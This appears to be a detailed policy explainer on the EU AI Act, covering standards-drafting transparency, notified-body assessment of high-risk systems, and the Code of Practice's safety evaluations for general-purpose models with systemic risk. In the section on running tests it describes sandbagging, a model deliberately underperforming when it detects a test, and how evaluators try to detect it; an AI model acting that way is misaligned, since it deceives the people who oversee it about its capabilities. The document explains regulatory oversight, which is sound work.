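Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public.

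Outsiders cannot easily check the charge without these records. The group requested the experts' affiliations and some of the minutes, and the Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The group could have asked the Commission to review this answer, but it went to the Ombudsman without doing so.

The Commission's defence is that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have enabled small companies and civil society to take part. Its officials also attend meetings, including those of a task group on inclusiveness. But without a list of participants' affiliations, the Commission has little information with which to check a report about balance.

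Groups from outside industry have some access to the standards work. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) includes a statement from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) follows the work and reports on it in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Their influence is harder to judge. A large company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting for years, which few charities or unions can do.

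The Ombudsman kept the inquiry open after the Commission's reply. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting of the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though she cannot force it to comply.

The European Ombudsman raised a deeper objection in the letter that opened the inquiry, arguing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. One such choice is how much worse a CV tool may perform for older applicants. An engineer can measure the gap, but has no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

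The Commission answers that it checks whether a standard agrees with the law but may not otherwise interfere in the technical content. This division works well enough for questions such as how firmly a toy's eye must be attached, but less well when the law asks for "appropriate" accuracy, because whoever sets the required level also decides what the law means in practice.

A standards committee can avoid the choice by prescribing only a procedure. Critics object that this reduces fundamental rights to paperwork, and they are right that a procedure alone does not limit discrimination. But some procedures are more useful than others. Requiring the recruitment firm to report results by age group would have exposed the gap in its invented test, even without a maximum, while requiring it merely to "consider" bias would not have.

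CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, lists the standard as a paid download. The usual justification for charging is that sales help fund the drafting. In 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, in a case that the campaign group Public.Resource.Org brought over toy safety standards. The ruling concerned the Commission's refusal to release its copies and did not require standards bodies to stop selling theirs. A rejected job applicant who wants to know what a company should have tested has less reason to pay for the standard than the company, which can treat the price as a business expense.

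The remaining complaint, that drafting is too slow, conflicts with the others because wider participation and more careful review take time. The October 2025 shortcut saves time by postponing the response to comments. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. But a small organisation that cannot send anyone to JTC 21 may have no other chance to object to a draft, and the shortcut allows JTC 21 to address that organisation's comment only after the standard is published.

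## When an outside body must assess a high-risk system

Most providers of Annex III systems will never need an outside assessor. The table shows when Article 43, as amended by the EU's AI Omnibus, requires one.

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
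| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | Notified body, under Annex VII |
| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | Internal control |

A system that is a regulated product and also has a use listed in Annex III follows the product's assessment procedure. Cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery are in Section B of Annex I, so they will get their AI requirements through their own product laws.

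The biometric area covers remote identification (recognising people at a distance), categorisation by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. In December 2026 no provider of such a system could qualify for the first row of the table, because the Commission had not cited any standard for the requirements on the system itself. Unless the Commission cites the missing standards or adopts common specifications by December 2027, every new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body.

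Providers can normally choose any notified body. But if the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the system, Article 43 requires a market surveillance authority to assess it instead.

### The steps in Annex VII

Annex VII of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to assess both a company's quality management system and its product's technical documentation. The product might be a camera system sold to football clubs for spotting banned supporters in a crowd.

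In its application, the company lists every AI system it develops under the same quality management system and includes the documentation for each. It also declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable answer.

The notified body audits the quality management system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. If the company later wants to change its procedures or add a product to the list of those covered, it must tell the body, which decides whether a new audit is needed.

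The body then examines the technical documentation and can also look at the evidence behind it. Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It could find out, for instance, whether the company tested its cameras on faces in rain and floodlight or only on passport photos.

If the file leaves doubts, the body may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". This is the biggest difference from internal control. But Annex VII does not define an adequate test or set a pass mark. The body has to judge whether, say, one false match per 10,000 spectators is acceptable, when that rate would wrongly flag about four people at each game in a full 40,000-seat stadium.

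JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18285 may make such judgements more consistent. According to VDE, it sets out the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. Even with a list of evidence types, the assessor would still have to decide how many false matches are acceptable.

The body may make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property continues to apply. Most assessments will therefore rely on documents, data and the system's outputs. If the camera company had built its product on a general-purpose model rented from a developer, it would probably not hold the parameters. The developer's duty to provide technical access might cover this, but Annex VII has no rule for a request that only the developer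 could fulfil.

If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate that identifies it and states the conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. Problems with the training data may be the most expensive to fix, because the company must retrain the system before applying again.

After certification, the body audits the company periodically and may test the system again. The company must open its premises for these audits, but Annex VII does not specify how often they take place. The company must also report any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Providers under internal control make this decision themselves.

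Jacobs and colleagues consider this continuing supervision essential. They argue that a single inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or its workings are opaque, so an assessor also has to know how the company deals with unexpected behaviour. Internal control, by contrast, includes no later audits.

### AI in regulated products

The maker of an AI-based heart monitor follows the assessment procedure in medical device law. The original AI Act added a check of the AI's technical documentation to such procedures, but not an audit of the maker's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that under some product laws a notified body could approve a learning system without checking how the manufacturer controls changes to it. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus would have added the audit but dropped the documentation check, which in their view would have replaced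 one gap with another.

Under the final law, a notified body that assesses AI in a regulated product has the same access to data and models, and the same power to test, as under Annex VII. It must also audit the quality management system and supervise it afterwards.

Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices, even dangerous ones, from third-party assessment, so the AI in them does not count as high-risk. Custom diagnostic software whose mistakes could kill a patient may therefore avoid both outside assessment and all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus did not close this gap, though Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend it.

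The Omnibus did narrow the high-risk category in another respect. The AI in a product is not high-risk merely because the product needs outside assessment for a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as harmless radio interference.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Notification* that notification is a country's official message to the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated a body.

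A company that wants to assess high-risk systems applies to a national notifying authority, usually with an accreditation certificate. An applicant without a certificate must supply other evidence that it meets the requirements, according to Springlex (2024), an online copy of the original Act. The requirements cover independence, competence, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity, according to DATUREX's *Recital 126* (2024), a reprint of the Act's explanation. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends accreditation under the standard for organisations that certify products, because the assessor has to examine a product as well as a management system.

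Accreditation is thus evidence for designation but does not replace it, although companies' publicity can suggest that accreditation is enough. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first accredited certification body for biometric AI under the Act and was "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" (DEKRA, 2026). The accreditation came from the Dutch accreditation council, and the announcement does not mention designation by a member state. BSI, a British standards and certification company, also calls itself accredited for biometric AI. Yet *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October BSI was still working towards designation and running Annex VII assessments as a pilot.

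Article 35 of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the notified bodies designated under the Act, with their permitted activities. The Commission publishes such lists in a public database called NANDO. Only an entry there shows that a body can issue a valid certificate, so press releases are a poor basis for counting notified bodies.

### The codes in Annex XIV

A notified body may assess only the types of AI for which a member state has designated it. The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that describe these types. A body applying for designation has to name the codes it wants.

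| Codes | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | One code for each of the 11 laws in Section A of Annex I |
| AIB | The biometric use | AIB 0201, remote identification; AIB 0203, emotion recognition |
| AIH | The technology | AIH 0204, machine learning on images and video; AIH 0301, generative AI and systems based on GPAI models; AIH 0401, emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

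The codes work in combination. For the stadium cameras, the company would look for a body with both AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. If it rebuilt the product on a general-purpose model, the body would also need AIH 0301. The legislators wanted assessors to understand both the use and the technology, since an expert in conventional face recognition may know little about how a language model fails.

Annex XIV does not list the skills, staff or equipment that each code requires, so national authorities have to decide what competence in generative AI means, and one country could be stricter than another. The Commission's Omnibus proposal mentions planned guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors, which could reduce these differences.

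AIH 0401 is especially unclear. It covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", but many agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 already covers. A cautious body would apply for both codes.

There is no code for CV sorting or credit scoring because these uses do not need a notified body. If the Commission required outside assessment for them, it would also have to add codes, and bodies would have to apply for those codes before accepting this work.

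### The temporary powers of existing product bodies

Many organisations are already notified bodies under laws on medical devices, lifts or other products. They may assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act if their existing notification included a check against the Act's main rules on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

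Existing bodies could lose the temporary power about six months before manufacturers are obliged to rely on it. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends in January 2028, but the rules for AI in regulated products do not apply until 2 August 2028.

Article 43 sets January 2028 as the deadline for applying but does not state that the power ends then. A body that applied on time and was still waiting could argue that it may continue. The recital supports the opposite reading, but recitals are not binding, and a manufacturer would take a risk by relying on a certificate issued after the deadline while the application was pending.

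The Omnibus is also meant to speed up designation. Where a product law provides for it, a body can submit a single application and undergo a single assessment for designation under both that law and the AI Act. It can also reuse documents from its existing designation, and one AI Act designation covers all the Section A laws under which it already works.

### Assessments under the AI Office

Under Article 75(1e), the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for assessing the high-risk systems it supervises when they need a third-party assessment before sale. The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the Office will not normally do it itself. The Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

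This pre-sale check applies to very few of the largest AI developers' products. The Office supervises systems that companies build on their own models, but not regulated products, which make up most of the systems that might need an outside assessment. The table applies the rules to five products that a model developer might sell.

| Developer's product | Outside assessment before sale | AI Office responsible for it |
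|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | No, because it is not high-risk | No |
| CV-sorting tool | No, internal control | No |
| Safety software for a power grid | No, internal control | No |
| Diagnostic software | Yes, if medical device law requires it | No, because regulated products are excluded |
| Face recognition for stadiums | Yes, while standards are incomplete | Yes |

Even the face recognition system would not need outside assessment if the developer could apply a full set of standards and chose internal control. If outside assessment were required and the developer sold the system to the police, Article 43 would make a market surveillance authority the assessor. The Omnibus does not explain how that role fits with the AI Office's responsibility.

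The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the underlying model. A social network that added emotion recognition to its video calls would therefore come under Article 75(1e) too. This group of systems is also likely to be small and mainly biometric.

In any of these cases, the notified body would assess a product for its intended purpose, not the dangerous capabilities of the underlying model, so Article 75(1e) adds little to frontier safety evaluation.

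### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Except under Article 75(1e) and the rules for public authorities, the provider chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment, so a strict body may lose customers to a lenient one. These companies also advertise certification. DEKRA, for example, promotes early certification as a "competitive differentiator" for the manufacturers it hopes to assess.

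The Act regulates the assessors themselves. National authorities check a body for conflicts of interest before designating it and monitor it afterwards, and the body must give reasons for its decisions. A body that approved obviously unsafe products would risk losing its designation and the business that depends on it. But that risk discourages gross failures more than small concessions, such as accepting a test set that is slightly too easy.

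The best-known failure under the medical device rules also shows how little an audit can achieve if the assessor sees only what the manufacturer wants to show. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits, although it had to act on evidence of a problem. The manufacturer had deceived its auditors, so the case does not prove that fees caused the failure.

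Annex VII is stronger on this point because it gives the outside body access to data and requires it to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. However, the body must judge for itself whether the provider's tests are satisfactory, and it has a reason to accept them if it wants to keep the provider as a customer.

Article 75(1e) reduces the problem by requiring the provider to apply to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a body and can withdraw the assignment. The provider still pays, but it can no longer reward a lenient assessor with its next contract. The legislators could have used this arrangement for all third-party assessments, but the Commission would then have had to organise far more of them.

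### Whether there will be enough assessors

Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, argues that its members may need entirely new designations under the AI Act. It expects designation procedures can start only after the EU and member states adopt implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess products. Under the Omnibus's recitals, bodies can apply at any time, but applying early does not help if the national authority is not ready to process the application.

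Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned the Commission about a shortage of assessors that could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Its members would benefit from easier designation, but they would also profit from the extra work, so they have little reason to exaggerate how long it will take them.

Experience with medical devices supports the warning. According to the European Commission's *Notified Bodies*, organisations have been able to apply for designation under the current medical device rules since November 2017. Almost nine years later, 51 bodies were active and an estimated 15,000 or more applications were waiting, nearly 300 for each body. In a Commission survey, 71% of the bodies reported that a medical device certificate takes more than 13 months. These figures come from *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a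 press release from a company that sells software to speed up such assessments.

According to the same press release, reviewing a technical file takes six to ten weeks, and most of the remaining time is spent on questions sent back to the manufacturer. More assessors would not shorten that part of the wait, but clearer standards might, because manufacturers would know what to include from the start. From February 2027, the EU will limit how long medical device assessments can take.

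If AI assessments took 13 months, a provider that wanted a certificate when the biometric rules begin on 2 December 2027 would have had to apply by early November 2026. The comparison with medical devices is probably too pessimistic for biometrics, because there are far fewer biometric AI systems than medical devices. The AI Act's grace period also covers types already on sale, while the medical device rules required new certificates for many devices already on the market.

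The comparison is closer for medical AI because manufacturers will depend on the same 51 notified bodies that already have a backlog. A manufacturer facing a similar wait would have to apply by early July 2027 to be ready for August 2028, possibly before its notified body is designated under the AI Act. Because of the grace period, a shortage would mainly hurt companies with new products.

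## What evaluations the Act requires of the most capable models

A general-purpose AI model needs no certificate, but if it has systemic risk, Article 55(1) of the Act gives its provider four duties:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
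- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The article does not name a test or set a pass mark. It requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, which can conflict because a standardised protocol can soon become outdated. Without a harmonised standard, most providers will look for the detail in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which turns the four duties into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the Commission.

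### Which models have systemic risk

Under Article 51, a GPAI model has systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In practice, most providers will find out whether their model qualifies by comparing its training compute with the threshold of 10^25 operations.

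A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute would be about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, so the Act would presume that the model has systemic risk. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate would be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

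The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

The 10^25 threshold is fixed, but the definition behind it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

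### The dispute over ESM3

ESM3 is a family of specialised AI models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon.

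Article 55 does not seem to apply to ESM3, because only a general-purpose model can count as having systemic risk. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines include models of "physical systems" among their examples of models that do not qualify.

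The Act itself is less clear about whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. One recital suggests that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But all of ESM3's tasks belong to protein science, and another recital gives text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible content.

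Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines, none of which needs a new law. They would also consider an amendment allowing the Commission to designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would settle the question more clearly but take much longer.

Their case that ESM3 is dangerous is tentative. They rated the seven steps by their own judgement, without experiments, and they cite other researchers who think such tools add little to the real-world risk. They also appear to have misstated the compute for the smallest version. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but its 1.4 billion parameters and their figure of 771 billion tokens yield only about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger number probably belongs to the biggest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model also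 misses the guidelines' compute criterion, and removing the language criterion would not be enough to cover it. Designation would also come too late for the copies people have already downloaded.

### Setting the limits in advance

Under the Code, the provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess risks and when it will consider them acceptable. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a free template with sample wording and blanks to fill in.

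For each systemic risk, the provider normally defines tiers. These must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one. The provider may use other criteria only where tiers are unsuitable, and never for the four risks that the Code specifies by name, one of which is cyber offence. The invented developer might choose these tiers for it:

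| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer will do |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Save a skilled attacker time | Monitor use |
| C2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in common software for an attacker with modest skills | Filter requests and answers, and strengthen protection against theft |
| C3 | Break into a well-defended company network without human help | Not release the model |

To make C2 measurable, the developer defines it as solving at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and the model may be improved after testing. The developer therefore treats a model that scores above 15% as if it had reached C2.

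As with the CV-sorting tool, the company chooses its own threshold. The Code would allow 20% or 40%, as long as the company can justify it. The recruitment firm could keep its threshold in its own files until an authority asked for it, but a signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its Framework within five business days of approving it.

A provider must approve its first Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A developer that plans its training run knows early that it will pass the threshold, so it will probably have to set its tiers before it sees the final test results. It can change them later if it records how and why. The Code does not forbid a company from raising its limit from 15% to 25% just before a release, but a regulator could see from the record that it had done so.

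In the Framework, the company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast could give the AI Office some warning of dangerous capabilities before a company has built them.

### From a list of risks to a test

Before release, the provider carries out a full risk assessment, beginning with a list of the risks that the model could pose. Four are compulsory:

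- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

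The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination and environmental damage. The provider has more discretion here because it first decides whether such a risk is systemic.

Next, the provider writes scenarios for each risk. In one scenario, a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals run, then locks their patient records for ransom.

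The provider also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as reports of past incidents, interviews with experts and data on what competing models can do. The Code requires this research to inform the design of the provider's tests. For example, if security researchers report that criminals usually give a model hacking tools and let it try many times, the provider should test its own model in the same way.

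After the tests, the provider models how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. In the hospital scenario, harm requires that the model find the flaw, the group use it before the software company repairs it, and the hospitals lack usable backups. A hacking test measures only the first of these conditions. The Code accepts numerical estimates or labels such as "moderate". Labels are easier to defend when the evidence is thin and harder for a regulator to prove wrong.

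### Appendix 3: how to run the tests

The Code lets providers choose their tests. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can notice behaviour they were not looking for. Appendix 3 lists conditions that the evaluations in a full risk assessment must meet.

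| Subject | What Appendix 3 requires |
|---|---|
| Rigour | Results that are accurate in the test setting, say something about the real world and can be reproduced |
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art effort to bring out the model's abilities and to prevent it from hiding them |
| Safeguards | Tests of whether the protections work, including under attack |
| Staff | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work |
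| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most |
| Compute and engineering | Enough for long runs and repeats, and for finding bugs that lower the score |
| Model access | Access suited to the test, including the version with the fewest safeguards |

According to the Code's glossary, rigour can involve using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating a test under different conditions. To show that a result applies outside the laboratory, a provider can document how the test environment differs from the real one. For the hacking tasks, for example, the developer would have to explain that its simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no security staff watching for intruders.

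When eliciting a model's capabilities, evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it in the scenario being tested and give it the tools it will have in real products. If customers will use the model as a coding agent that can run programs, a test in which it can only write text is inadequate.

The Code also requires evaluators to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on purpose because it detects a test. Access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, may help evaluators detect this. Depending on the test, they may also need access to the model's internal activations or the raw scores it assigns to possible next words.

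Apart from the 20 days, Appendix 3 gives few figures. It calls for "adequate" staffing and compute, and for model access "as appropriate". "State of the art" is a stricter standard. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A company that tests as well as all its competitors could therefore still fall short. The company may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

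These conditions apply to the provider's own evaluators and to the independent ones it must normally bring in as well.

### An invented example: testing for cyber offence

The developer does not have to start with the most expensive test. In Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a group that includes several AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, the proposal is to begin with cheap tests and move to harder ones if the results suggest danger. They compare three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software:

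- HonestCyberEval directs the model to sections of code that contain artificial flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk. Success proves less.
- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more types of task, but is harder to set up.
- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable statistics. It also appears to cost the most to run.

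EU law gives the AI Office a reason to accept this order. Under the principle of proportionality, an authority may not impose a burden if a lighter one would work equally well. But Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for deciding when two evaluations are equally informative.

The model does well on the cheap test, so its developer builds a more realistic one. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval as the recruitment firm did, but uses the upper end (with a plus sign instead of a minus in the formula) because a high score here is a sign of danger.

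| Test conditions | Tasks solved | Rate | Upper end of the interval | Limit of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 10 of 200 | 5% | about 8.0% | Below |
| Ten attempts with hacking tools | 24 of 200 | 12% | about 16.5% | Not ruled out |
| Ten attempts with hacking tools, more tasks | 120 of 1,000 | 12% | about 14.0% | Below |
| As above, on a version that does not refuse | 220 of 1,000 | 22% | about 24.6% | Exceeded |

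If the developer had stopped after the first test, it would have reported that the model was harmless. Careless testing of a CV tool often produces a bad score, which the firm has a reason to fix, but careless testing of dangerous capabilities makes a model look safer and lets the company release it sooner. The Code therefore puts great emphasis on elicitation.

The last two rows differ because the ordinary model refused many of the tasks. The test without refusals measures what the model could do for someone who found a way around its refusals.

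The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. If a model had a 12% chance of solving each task in one attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would raise its success rate to 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. The real increase is usually smaller because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries. Still, two companies could report very different rates for the same model if one allowed one attempt and the other allowed ten.

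### Deciding whether to release the model

At 22%, the model has reached tier C2. Under the Code, the developer may continue to develop the model, use it internally or sell it only if the developer determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

The developer adds a filter that checks requests and answers, and limits the strongest cyber functions to security companies it has vetted. It then asks expert testers to get around these protections. Suppose they solve 30 of the 1,000 tasks, or 3%, with the upper end of the confidence interval at about 4.1%. The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

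That conclusion depends on the filter continuing to work. The Code therefore requires the developer to consider how likely its safeguards are to become less effective, for example if someone publishes a new way to disguise requests.

It also depends on the parameters staying secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filter and train it not to refuse, so the 22% result would apply again. The Code requires protection against at least insiders and outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The developer must also consider any other attackers it expects, which could include foreign intelligence services for a model this capable. If the developer offered the parameters for download, a filter on its own servers would not help, and it would have to justify the release taking the model's full capabilities into account.

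### Reports, monitoring and repeat tests

The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must describe how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when evaluators bring out everything the model can do, so it would include both the 4.1% and the 22%. Finally, it must name the conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold.

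For each relevant evaluation, the developer attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to check a success rate, but they may reveal a basic fault, such as a broken tool that made every task impossible.

The AI Office must normally receive the report by the time the model is released, but unlike a notified body assessing a biometric system, it does not have to approve anything first. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

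Testing also has to start before the final assessment. During development, the provider runs lighter tests at points it chose in its Framework, for instance each time training compute doubles. After release, it monitors how people use the model and gives suitable outside researchers free access to it. If the model is involved in a serious incident, the provider must send a first report within a set time of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyberattack, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

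A provider must update its Model Report when something seriously weakens its reasons for considering the model safe. This could be an incident, a new tool, or a better evaluation method that casts doubt on the earlier results. If the provider changes the model in a way that weakens those reasons, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the provider normally sends an update every six months.

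### The "similarly safe" rule

A company that releases a slightly modified model can avoid some of this work. For each risk separately, it may classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if three conditions hold:

- It does not foresee any materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
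- It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer might release a smaller, cheaper version of its model three months later. If the version qualifies for cyber offence, the developer does not need independent evaluators for that risk, before release or as part of its monitoring. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer does not need to provide the six-monthly updates either. The developer may also be able to reuse parts of its previous assessment, but it still has to run benchmarks and explain in its Model Report why the version qualifies.

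The reference model must usually have completed the full assessment. The Code makes an exception for models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. These can serve as references without having gone through the assessment, if the provider knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable.

Another possible weakness is that small increases can add up. If each new version scored two points higher than the last and then became the reference for the next, the fifth new version would score ten points above the original. The company would have to argue each time that the increase did not matter, and the AI Office would need to compare reports over time to notice the pattern. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

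### The Code's legal weight

Article 55 is binding, and until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the voluntary Code adequate for this purpose.

Following the Code is evidence in the developer's favour, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, as the Omnibus's recitals confirm. The AI Office can still conclude that the developer's tests were inadequate. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Because so many requirements depend on words such as "appropriate", the developer and the AI Office could also disagree about whether the developer had followed the Code at all.

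Signing the Code still has advantages. The European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also take part in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

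A company that does not sign the Code must show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means. It could still follow most of the Code and explain where it departs from it. This might suit a company that objects to a few measures, but it would have to defend each alternative separately.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that may have no model with systemic risk, in which case the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier testing the Code covers.

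The list has also become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and at least one company on an earlier version, Accexible, is no longer listed. The Commission does not explain why on its page.

xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same safety evaluation commitments as the full signatories. It must find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

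Meta refused to sign the Code. According to ALLAI (2025), an organisation that works on AI policy, Meta was concerned that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. That concern is a stronger argument against the Act than against signing, because Meta must evaluate any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market whether or not it signs. Refusing could still make sense if Meta believes the Code demands more than Article 55, since it could then do less and argue that the law requires no more.

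DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list, but a company's absence does not show that it considered the Code and rejected it.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused and xAI signed only in part, so companies had a choice, although the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines gives them a strong reason to sign.

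## Independent evaluators hired by model developers

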